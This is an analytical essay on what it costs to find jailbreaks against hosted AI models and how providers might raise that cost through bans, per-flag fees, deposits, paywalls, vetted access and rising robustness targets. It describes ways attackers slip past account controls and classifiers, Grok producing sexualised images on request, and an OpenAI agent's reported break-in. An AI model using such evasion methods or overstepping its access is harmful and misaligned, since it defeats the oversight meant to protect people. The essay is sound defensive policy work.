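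Attackers also spread their traffic across companies. In a joint US warning about Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe traffic that passed through developers' own services, cloud platforms and intermediaries, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. No single company could see all of it. The agencies advise companies to share information, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

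These signals also fit a jailbreak search. Someone who expects to lose an account within minutes has a strong reason to use it at full speed, which makes the account stand out.

No provider has published the share of jailbreak searches that it detects. The nearest figure is Anthropic's estimate, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new measures cut the data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific version, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Much of that drop probably came from restricting access to Claude's reasoning, so the estimate doesn't show how many accounts or campaigns Anthropic catches. The company also can't count distillation that it fails to detect.

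Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, which shows that it can find large networks. But the companies behind these networks often collected millions of exchanges before they were banned. A jailbreak search needs far fewer exchanges, so detecting it after a few weeks may be too late.

### Where these controls fail

Account controls do little to stop a search that needs few queries. PAIR's successful attacks on one open-weight model took ten queries on average. If a hosted model were equally weak and its provider flagged every query but banned accounts only after 20 flags, an average successful attack would need only one account. In FAR.AI's test, random search needed about 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, or about 240 queries at roughly 15 per candidate. If the provider flagged half of those queries and used the same ban threshold, the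 attacker would lose six accounts, worth $12 in total.

Bans add most to the cost of breaking models that are already hard to break, because a weak classifier flags few queries and so triggers few bans. A stronger classifier forces the attacker to send more queries and flags more of them, which raises both the token bill and the number of accounts needed.

The provider can't see a search that runs on the attacker's own computer. Libon and colleagues treat this computation as free in their framework because the provider's limits apply only to queries it receives. If a jailbreak developed on a downloaded model transfers to the hosted target, the attacker may not lose any accounts.

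Attackers can also get around some limits by spreading a search over time. Suppose a provider bans an account at its 20th flag in a month and resets the count each month. An attacker with 100 accounts could trigger 1,900 flags a month without losing an account, enough to finish a search with 1,000 flags in about 16 days. A search with 330,000 flags would take more than 14 years, and the provider would replace the model and its classifiers many times before then. Waiting therefore helps most with fairly small searches, and it would help less if the provider's monitoring linked the accounts.

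Controls at one company may also send attackers to another, as Anthropic acknowledges about distillation. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At Claude Opus 5.5's current input price, each trillion tokens would cost $4 million. A provider that bans heavy users loses paying customers, and a competitor may want their business.

### The cost to honest heavy users

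A strict ban rule can catch people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. If a jailbreak classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, a company that sent 20,000 of them would get 20 flags on average and lose its account under the rule in the example. Many businesses send that many requests in a day.

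The provider could look at the share of queries that are flagged instead of the total number. In the example, the classifier flags 50% of the attacker's queries and 0.1% of the honest company's, so the two are easy to tell apart. An attacker could lower the share by mixing in harmless queries, and Anthropic has seen reseller networks mix distillation traffic with other customers' requests. But to bring the share down from 50% to 1%, the attacker would have to send 50 times as many queries. At the same price per query, the token bill would rise from $330 to $16,500.

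Safety researchers are harder to tell apart from attackers because they send the same kinds of queries. Under the example's rule, a researcher testing jailbreaks would lose an account after 40 queries. FAR.AI sent 40,000 queries to each model in the first stage of its random search alone, so it would have lost 1,000 accounts per model. AISI avoided the problem because the companies had exempted its accounts from bans. Researchers without an exemption risk losing access if they run a large test on a hosted model, and a company that grants exemptions can choose who gets to test its models.

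Tighter identity checks can affect the same people. Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Some honest customers also object to handing over personal data. In *Tell HN*, a forum post from October 2025, retube complained that OpenAI took payment for API credit, then asked for identification through an outside company and refused a refund. The user planned to switch to DeepSeek. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

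Providers could quietly give suspicious users worse answers instead of banning them. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the replies sent to users suspected of distillation. The same tactic could disrupt an automated jailbreak search, because the attacker's judge could no longer tell reliably whether the provider had blocked an attempt.

When safeguards are hidden, honest users can't tell that they have been affected either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it quietly downgraded some requests, and Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers who learned of this from a 319-page safety document. Willison (2026) quotes an apology in which Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because attackers can probe them. Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and began telling users whenever it moved a flagged request to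 an older model. These notices let researchers know which model produced a result, but they also give an attacker's software a clear signal after every failed attempt.

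## Price as a safeguard

Providers could try to deter automated jailbreak searches by making them more expensive. Unlike a ban, an extra charge lets an honest customer flagged by mistake keep using the service. How well the charge deters attackers depends mainly on whether it falls on everyone or mostly on them.

### How long a surcharge lasts

Suppose a provider multiplies all its prices by m, and prices then fall by a factor of g each year. After t years, an attacker pays m/gᵗ times the original price. The surcharge has worn off when that ratio reaches 1, so it lasts

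t = ln(m) / ln(g)

years.

| Surcharge | g = 10 | g = 5 | g = 1.9 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 1.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 1.4 years | 3.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years | 25.3 years |

The first two columns use the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of performance, and the last two use the slower fall in the list prices of economy and flagship models. The developer can keep the surcharge for as long as it likes against an attacker who must break one particular flagship. The faster rates apply to an attacker who can use any model with a certain level of ability. The surcharge may stop deterring that attacker even sooner if an open-weight model reaches that level within a few months.

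If g = 10, the provider would need a tenfold surcharge after one year and a hundredfold surcharge after two to keep the attacker's bill from falling. That amounts to freezing prices, so honest customers would never benefit from cheaper inference.

A uniform surcharge would also do little to deter a well-funded attacker. Multiplying prices by ten would raise the cost of AISI's queries against Anthropic's classifiers from $330 to $3,300, which a criminal group demanding $1.5 million from a single victim could easily pay. The same increase would raise a company's annual token bill from $100,000 to $1 million.

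### Lessons from spam

Email had a similar problem, because sending bulk mail cost almost nothing. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, argued against ordinary usage fees because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. They proposed that the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, an approach now called proof of work. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve but easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work needed for each. In one example, solving takes 10 seconds and checking takes a hundredth of a second.

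In Hashcash, the best-known version, the computer looks for a string whose hash (a short digital fingerprint) starts with a set number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work, so 3.3 more zeros cancel a tenfold fall in the price of computing, but honest senders have to do the extra work too.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would need to be to make spam unprofitable. Assuming that spammers could earn 0.1 cents per message, they found that the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds. The average honest machine sent about 60 a day, so the limit was 33 times normal use. Spammers could buy machines up to four times faster than other people's, which reduced the margin to about 8 times normal use.

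Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 messages per machine, only about four times normal use. Many honest senders send far more than average. In data from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, these limits would have affected 0.6% to 1.6% of customers by daily volume and 5% to 13% by hourly volume. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable against spam.

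One response was to require proof of work only from suspicious senders. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed using existing spam filters to decide which messages should need it. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to distillation, or model copying. Its system estimates how much information each user has extracted and sets harder puzzles for users who extract more than an honest customer would.

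In a test on a model that recognises handwritten digits, an honest user's 10,000 queries took 84 seconds instead of 74. An attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated images had to wait almost six hours. But the most accurate copy of the model came from an attacker whose 8,000 images of handwritten digits looked like normal queries, so the wait rose only from 59 to 67 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton's margin between honest and abusive use is also a good test for charges on jailbreak searches. A uniform surcharge fails this test because it raises everyone's bill by the same proportion. A charge on flagged requests passes if the classifier rarely flags honest customers, although attackers who split a project into harmless-looking pieces would escape it.

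The economics of spam apply less well to jailbreak search. A spammer earns a fraction of a cent per message, so even a tiny charge can remove the profit. A jailbreak searcher may need only one success and can afford to spend up to the full value of that success on the search. Paid AI services don't need the puzzles because they can already bill their customers.

### A fee for each flagged request

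xAI already has a charge of this kind. As of late October 2026, xAI's developer documentation lists a "$0.05 usage guideline violation fee per request" for violations that its system catches before Grok starts to answer. If the system catches the violation later, the customer pays the normal price of generating the reply. xAI gives no reason for the fee and lists it for only one of its programming interfaces. A query to Grok 4.7 with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs half a cent, so the fee is ten times the price of such a query.

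A five-cent fee on each of the 330,000 flagged requests assumed in the earlier ban example would cost the attacker $16,500, on top of $330 for tokens. An honest user with one false flag in 1,000 requests would pay five cents, plus about $5 for tokens at Grok's prices. To cost the attacker as much, a uniform price increase would have to raise all prices to 51 times their current level, which would take the honest user's bill from about $5 to about $255.

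A fixed fee per flagged query also doesn't shrink when tokens get cheaper. It becomes less effective only if attackers find ways to trigger fewer flags, such as developing a jailbreak on a downloaded model first. But it adds little to the cost of breaking a model that is easy to jailbreak. If xAI flagged half of the roughly 240 queries that random search needs to break Grok 4.5, the fees would total $6.

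Deterring an attacker who expects $1.5 million from a successful jailbreak would take a much higher fee, more than $4.55 per flag, assuming 330,000 flags. The honest user would then pay an extra $4.55 per 1,000 requests, nearly doubling the bill. A lower fee might be enough if an open-weight model could do much of the same job.

Anthropic bills for some requests to its Fable models even if a classifier blocks them before Claude has written anything. The policy covers blocks related to biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models. Anthropic says it does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

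If a provider doesn't bill for blocked requests, that part of an attacker's search is free. Some services have worked this way. In *Imagen 3.0 Model Failure Pricing Implications*, a Google Cloud forum thread, Arj asked whether customers pay for images that the system refuses to make and was told that they generally shouldn't. A forum reply is weak evidence of Google's policy.

Anthropic's charge for a blocked request presumably covers the input tokens, since the model hasn't produced any output. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so 330,000 of them would cost $3,300. At Haiku 5.5's price, they would cost $33. A charge tied to token prices therefore adds least to the cost of attacking cheap models, which is a weakness when a flagship model shares its classifiers with a cheaper one.

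### Deposits

A provider could also ask each customer for a deposit and keep it if the account breaks the rules. If the customer loses a deposit of D dollars at the kth flag, an attacker who uses up the account pays D/k dollars per flag. With a $20 deposit and a limit of 20 flags, each flag costs $1. In the earlier example, an attacker who went through 16,500 accounts would lose $330,000.

An honest customer who stays below the limit gets the deposit back and loses only the interest, which is $1 a year at 5%. Unlike a fee for each flag, a deposit doesn't charge customers for occasional false flags. However, as with bans, the limit would have to depend on how many requests a customer sends.

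A deposit also protects against attackers who use disposable payment cards and leave their bills unpaid, because the provider already holds the money. A violation fee needs similar protection, such as a prepaid balance. If the provider bans an account at its 20th flag, a $1 balance covers all 20 five-cent fees.

IronPort's Bonded Sender was a similar scheme for email, and Laurie and Clayton suggested it might have a role for mailing lists. No leading AI company appears to require a deposit that customers lose for misuse. The forum complaint about OpenAI's identity check and refused refund gives some idea of how people might react to losing one.

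### Removing free access

A provider can also limit a risky feature to paying customers. The social network X did this in January 2026, after users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs. These users mostly asked openly, and Grok complied, so the case is evidence about paywalls but not about jailbreak search.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). They conservatively estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. People could still make images for free in the standalone app, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*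 (2026) reported the next day.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) also found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall can reduce the number of images without changing what they show, so the fall suggests that X had also added filters, or that the people asking for such images were less willing to pay than other users. On 14 January, X announced a technical block on revealing edits of real people. The block also covered premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), so X did not rely on the paywall alone for long.

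X called the paywall an "extra layer of protection", according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), and ForkLog (2026) reports that the aim was to hold abusers accountable. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, doubted that payment details would identify abusers. He told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, one of the people targeted, said that many of the accounts harassing her already had paid verification.

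A subscription mainly deters people who would misuse a feature once or twice. St. Clair's subscription cost $8 a month, a small part of the budget for a long search. Ending free access does remove one way for attackers to avoid paying for queries, and it gives the provider payment records that may help link accounts.

### Vetted access

Anthropic relies on vetting instead of a high price to restrict access to its most capable cybersecurity and biology model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the restricted Mythos 5.2 at the same token prices as the public Fable 5.2. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, both cost less than half as much as the earlier Mythos Preview.

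OpenAI also checks who its customers are. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for defensive security work, in April 2026 and planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, and doesn't approve every request.

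Approved accounts are valuable to thieves. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since September, individual members have needed a passkey stored on a physical device to keep their access. A stolen password alone is not enough to log in. This protection may not cover API keys, which programs use without a person logging in.

Dwork and Naor proposed a similar exception for email. Their puzzles could include a secret shortcut that let approved bulk senders avoid most of the work for a fee. Vetting lets a provider make access harder for strangers than for a hospital or a security team. But the provider has to check every applicant, and an approved customer can still misuse the model.

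Anthropic says it restricts Mythos because people could misuse it for cyberattacks or weapons, but it doesn't give safety as a reason for the model's price. No leading provider appears to have said it keeps ordinary token prices high to deter attackers. The only pricing decisions that Anthropic and X have justified on safety grounds are billing for blocked requests and ending free access to one feature.

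### Objections and replies

If an attacker uses a stolen key and the search triggers $16,500 in violation fees, the key's owner gets the bill, not the attacker. Attackers got around proof of work in the same way, by using hijacked machines. The fees could still help the owner notice the theft, since $16,500 stands out more than $330, and the provider could send a warning after the first few. But the provider would have to decide whether to refund the victim.

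Rivals can also undercut a provider that charges more. This is a serious problem for a uniform surcharge, because honest customers would leave along with the attackers. Competition has pushed prices down. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the base price of Fable 5.1 unchanged and cut the price of cached input by 75%. The cut also makes automated searches cheaper. A violation fee gives honest customers little reason to leave, since most would hardly notice it. Attackers may still move to a rival with no fee if its model can do what they need.

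Some critics object that the provider would profit from abuse. A spokesperson for the UK prime minister said X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The domestic abuse charity Refuge called the paywall "the monetisation of abuse", but accepted that it might slightly reduce the number of images and make abusers easier to trace. A provider that keeps violation fees also has a reason to flag too many requests. Dwork and Naor suggested giving the fees for bulk mail to the recipients, because the fees were meant to deter junk mail, not to cover costs. An AI company could similarly use violation fees to pay for jailbreak bounties. The $16,500 from the example would cover one reward of $15,000, the most that Anthropic offered in its early classifier contest.

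But giving the money away doesn't remove a provider's interest in selling more tokens. A high price for everyone would reduce sales, which may be one reason providers prefer narrower charges.

False flags are the hardest problem because they affect some users more than others. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports Anthropic as saying that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A biologist or security tester could have a much higher rate. If a classifier flagged 20% of a biologist's requests, a fee of five cents per flag would add $10 per 1,000 requests to a token bill of about $5. An attacker whose requests were flagged half the time would pay only 2.5 times as much in fees per request as the biologist. Laurie and Clayton considered even a margin of 4 to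 8 times too small for email.

Anthropic reduces the cost of a false flag by giving some customers a credit when they send a blocked request to another model. The credit lets them pay the lower cached rate for the text they resend. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, requests blocked by Haiku 5.5 are excluded. A provider could also waive the fee for each account's first few flags, but an attacker with many accounts could exploit this. If the first 20 flags were free and the provider banned accounts at the 20th, the attacker would never pay the fee.

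Safety researchers may still be better off with a fee than a ban. If half of the 40,000 queries in the first stage of FAR.AI's random search had triggered a five-cent fee, FAR.AI would have paid $1,000 per model instead of losing 1,000 accounts.

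## Should robustness targets rise with attacker budgets?

A robustness target is the level of attack that a developer, standard or regulator requires a safeguard to withstand. If falling inference prices let attackers afford more attempts every year, a fixed target protects less every year, just as a surcharge on tokens deters them less.

### How quickly a fixed target decays

Suppose a search costs C dollars today, the price per attempt falls by a factor of g each year, and nothing else changes. After t years, the same search costs C/gᵗ. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5's safeguard is $14,200. If attempts get ten times cheaper every year, that figure falls to $1,420 after one year and $142 after two. To keep it at $14,200, the developer has to make the attack require ten times as many attempts each year.

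| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until the search costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $1,420 | $142 | 1.2 |
| 5-fold | $2,840 | $568 | 1.6 |
| 1.9-fold | $7,474 | $3,934 | 4.1 |
| 1.2-fold | $11,833 | $9,861 | 14.6 |

The last two rows use the list-price trends for economy and flagship models. Only the flagship row applies to an attacker who has to query Fable 5 itself. The first two rows apply to an attacker who will accept any equally capable model, so once a cheaper model is as capable as Fable 5, its developer will need safeguards as strong as Fable 5's.

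The arithmetic also covers only token costs, and skilled labour and replacement accounts don't get cheaper as token prices fall. The case for raising targets is therefore strongest when tokens are most of an attacker's costs, as they are for someone who already has the search software and rarely gets banned.

### The precedent of key lengths

Cryptographers have been adjusting to cheaper computing for decades. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) worked out how long a cipher's key had to be to withstand attackers with different budgets, assuming the attackers had no shortcut and had to try keys one after another.

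| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

*From Blaze and colleagues. The times are for the fastest hardware that each budget allowed.*

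DES, the US government's standard cipher at the time, had a 56-bit key, which was adequate against a hacker but useless against a large company. An intelligence agency's budget was 750,000 times the hacker's, but withstanding the agency took only 25 more bits than withstanding the hacker.

Blaze and colleagues wanted encrypted data to stay secret for 20 years, and they expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every 18 months. That meant adding about 14 bits to the key length, so they recommended keys of at least 90 bits. Because strong encryption took hardly more computing power to run than weak encryption, they advised giving all data in a system the level of protection that its most sensitive information needed.

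*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) turned this into a general method. Its key lengths depend on how long the information needs protection, how much safety margin the user wants, how attackers' computing resources will grow, and how quickly methods of attack will improve. Lenstra and Verheul started from the effort needed to break DES in 1982, when they judged it safe for commercial use, and projected that effort forward. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 100-fold in ten years, and they assumed that attackers' budgets double over the same period. The effort needed to break a system therefore has to grow 200-fold each decade to stay out of an attacker's reach.

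For RSA, a cipher that mathematicians keep finding better ways to attack, they also assumed that new methods halve the work of breaking it every 18 months. That adds another factor of 100 per decade, for a total of about 20,000.

Jailbreak search, like attacks on ciphers, grows through cheaper attempts, larger budgets and better methods. The price of an attempt is falling much faster than it did for ciphers. A tenfold fall each year cancels out 3.3 bits of key length, so the 14 bits that Blaze and colleagues added to cover 20 years would last about four.

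Standards bodies still set minimum key lengths by date. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 112 bits from NIST for use until 2030, 128 from the French and German security agencies, and 256 from the US National Security Agency.

### Why models have no key length

No known change to a language model multiplies an attacker's work as predictably as a longer key does.

The best recent improvements in robustness have been large but irregular. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the share of held-out jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%, at least a 17-fold improvement. If that held for every attack, it would offset about 15 months of inference prices falling tenfold a year. But Anthropic measured the improvement on a fixed set of attempts, and AISI's adaptive search later got past classifiers of this kind. Developers also can't get another 17-fold improvement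 just by adding more classifiers of the same kind.

Testers also have to measure a model's robustness by attacking it. If n attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The test therefore supports an average cost per successful attack of only a third of what the n attempts would cost an attacker. To support a target of $1.42 million, a tester has to make $4.26 million worth of attempts without success. Cheaper inference doesn't raise this total, because the tester also pays less per attempt, but if the price per attempt halves, the tester has to make twice as many.

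Ciphers are not perfectly predictable either. Lenstra and Verheul warn that a single bright idea can make a system much weaker than anyone expected, as when a new type of attack suddenly broke a popular family of ciphers in the 1980s. They could mostly set this risk aside because the systems they covered had survived years of public study. Safeguards for language models have been studied for much less time, and researchers keep finding new kinds of attack on them.

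The largest difference between encryption and jailbreak defenses is how stronger protection affects honest users. They barely notice a longer encryption key, so everyone can have protection against an intelligence agency, but a stricter classifier blocks more of their harmless requests. Developers therefore have a reason to ask exactly how strong an attacker they have to stop.

### Whose budget counts

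*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers by their resources into five classes, the highest being the best-resourced state operations, and defines a security level to match each. Experts helped rate how feasible 38 ways of stealing a model's weights were for each class. Eight were probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for at least one of the top two, so protecting against states takes different measures as well as stronger ones.

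*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same attacker classes to the theft of research ideas. It describes what it would take to stop a given attacker and leaves the developer to decide which attacker to plan for. A developer can choose a high level of protection for one asset and a low level for another. Jailbreak targets could work the same way, with protection against well-funded groups for one kind of harm and against amateurs for another.

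The classes don't transfer directly, because RAND left the misuse of ordinary access to a model outside its scope. For weapons, developers worry most about novices, who need far more help than a state with its own scientists. RAND also warns that the usual way of estimating an attack's cost is misleading when the attacker is a state. Developing a tool to break into a web browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one can use it again for much less. A group that has already built software for finding jailbreaks can also reuse it for much less than it cost to develop.

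For criminals who want money, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack

If an attack requires a jailbreak, the attacker has to recover the cost of finding it. A criminal who expects to make $2 per victim needs 7,100 victims to cover a $14,200 search, but only 710 to cover a $1,420 search. Cheaper searches therefore make smaller crimes worthwhile, so more people have a reason to search even if nobody's budget grows.

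Carlini and colleagues tested part of this argument on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool for finding passwords and card numbers cost $1.50 to run on all of them. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 but found about twice as many passwords. At those prices, a thief would do better with the language model if each password was worth more than 40 cents. If the model became ten times cheaper, that threshold would fall to about three cents.

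The formula covers only attackers who want a profit. Carlini and colleagues set aside governments and people who act out of ideology or curiosity. The people most likely to want a biological weapon may accept a large financial loss, so their budget is what limits them.

Bernstein (2015), a cryptographer, criticises the idea of setting security by what an attack is worth, which he calls the "attacker economist" approach. He argues that real attackers sometimes carry out unprofitable attacks, and that the approach leaves out damage that brings the attacker no benefit. He adds that defenders are bad at estimating what an attacker stands to gain, and that published costs are usually for a single break, whereas attackers reuse their work. Breaking an RSA key is expensive, but it lets the attacker forge any number of signatures. Similarly, a universal jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find costs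 $14.20 per question if the attacker asks 1,000 questions.

As an example of how such estimates go wrong, Bernstein cites an argument from 2000 that nobody would spend $10 million to break a key worth $10,000. Its author predicted that a 768-bit RSA key would withstand public efforts until 2019, but researchers broke one in 2009.

Bernstein also objects to targets based on the average cost of an attack, because an attacker may succeed early. If attempts are independent and a success costs A dollars on average, someone who spends B dollars succeeds with probability

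1 − e^(−B/A)

An attacker who can afford the average cost has a 63% chance, and one who can afford half of it still has a 39% chance. To hold the chance to q, the average cost has to be

A = B / −ln(1 − q)

For an attacker with $30,000 and a 1% chance of success, the robustness target A is about $3 million at current prices. If the safeguard has to last L years, the developer must multiply A by g^L, where g is the factor by which prices fall each year. At the slow rate for flagship list prices, the target for two years is $4.3 million. If prices fall tenfold a year, the target for just one year is $30 million. Even if the safeguard meets its target, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 such attackers succeeds if they try independently.

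### From effort to expected harm

Instead of choosing a dollar figure, a developer could set a limit on harm and work backwards from it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

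The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each tester needs. Constant bans would interrupt the work, so instead of banning testers, the system tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account.

Experts then estimate how many people a year will try to cause the harm (a), the damage from each success (D), how long people keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. The expected harm per year is

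a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work and f(t) is the distribution of how many days people are willing to spend. Without safeguards, someone who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers. With safeguards the same answers take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on getting past the safeguards. Some people give up before then, so the harm falls.

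In an invented example, a novice needs 100 answers and asks for five a day, which takes 20 days on an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, the project takes 120 days. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 120, the safeguards cut the number who get all the answers by 90%. If a cheap automated search then makes evasion ten times faster, the project takes 30 days. If 40% of novices would persist that long, the safeguards cut the number by only 20%.

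The model therefore gives a reason to raise the technical target when searches get cheaper, and shows by how much. There is no need to raise it if evasion takes so long that almost everyone still gives up after it becomes ten times faster, because the expected harm hardly changes.

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to test the model before launch and for as long as it is on sale, using tools and resources at least as good as the attackers', so the results reflect cheaper inference. If the results predict too much risk, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to use it. A month would be too long for a harm that someone can cause in a few days.

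They also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. This removes the cheapest ones first, which is useful if the developer can fix them. But as searches get cheaper, a standing offer of thousands of dollars will attract more sellers, so the developer's total bill could rise.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its main weakness is that nobody knows precisely what a and D are or how long people would persist, and cautious guesses for all three can make an AI model with tolerable risk look dangerous. Developers can still use the calculation to see which inputs matter. It also allows for protections outside the AI model, such as repairing vulnerable infrastructure, which reduce the damage or the chance of success without making jailbreaks harder.

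### Whether defenders can keep pace

Cheaper inference helps defenders too, but they have to screen every customer's queries. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added about 0.24 cents to the cost of a one-cent query. If all prices fall tenfold, the same classifiers would add 0.024 cents to a query that costs 0.1 cents. A provider that kept spending 0.24 cents per query could do ten times as much screening, but the screening would cost more than twice as much as the query itself. An attacker's budget doesn't shrink when queries get cheaper.

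Better design has helped defenders more than cheaper computing has. Constitutional Classifiers++, the 2026 successor to Constitutional Classifiers, cost one-fortieth as much to run as a single classifier that read every exchange in full. A provider can spend some of that saving on examining the few suspicious exchanges more closely, where extra computing helps most.

Reasoning is another way to use computing to make models more robust. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI let two of its early reasoning models think for longer before answering, without training them on the attacks. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models used more computing. The exceptions included attacks that exploited ambiguities in the rules the model was supposed to follow. Longer reasoning also makes each attempt more expensive, so it both lowers p and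 raises c in the formula c/p. It comes closer to an adjustable key length than any other known defence, though honest customers also pay for the extra tokens.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe and colleagues, compared how much attackers and defenders gain from additional computing. The defence was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. Attackers gained more on every model tested. The trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as models got larger, but that is an extrapolation from open-weight models far smaller than today's flagships.

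Developers can also search for jailbreaks themselves and fix what they find. OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 cost roughly 50 times FAR.AI's bound, at the processor rent assumed earlier. Suppose a developer spends 50 times as much as an attacker, both search in the same way, and every fix works. For any single weakness, the chance that the developer misses it and the attacker finds it is at most

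(50/51)^50 × 1/51 ≈ 0.7%

This maximum doesn't change if inference gets cheaper for both sides, because it depends only on the ratio of their spending. But if the model has 100 weaknesses of the worst kind, the attacker has about an even chance of finding at least one. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker with a new method, because the developer has not searched in the same way.

Some of defenders' costs, such as the cost of investigating an incident, don't fall with token prices. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda cites estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing that OpenAI used to investigate a break-in by one of its own agents in July 2026. Most of the agent's 17,600 recorded actions had failed, and the successful ones were hidden among them. A jailbreak search also leaves thousands of failures in the logs, although investigating the search would probably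 be a much smaller task.

Blocking harmless requests is a more persistent problem. Cheaper computing may make classifiers more accurate, but each still needs a threshold for separating a security engineer's request from a criminal's.

### Three other ways to set the target

The simplest alternative is a fixed minimum that applies to every developer, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. Timm and colleagues argue that deciding how robust a model must be is complex because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. Requiring known defences against readily available attacks is much easier. A developer can use a list to check compliance, and a regulator doesn't have to guess attackers' budgets.

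Timm and colleagues plan to revise the list as attackers and defenders develop new tools and models become more capable, and they have left adaptive attacks for later versions. Until they add those, a model can pass even if an adaptive search comes to cost only a few dollars. A fixed minimum therefore works best when developers also set higher targets for their models' most dangerous abilities.

A second approach is to set requirements by the severity of the harm a jailbreak allows. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A high score would require a faster response. Anthropic says it will begin deploying fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms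 their severity. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

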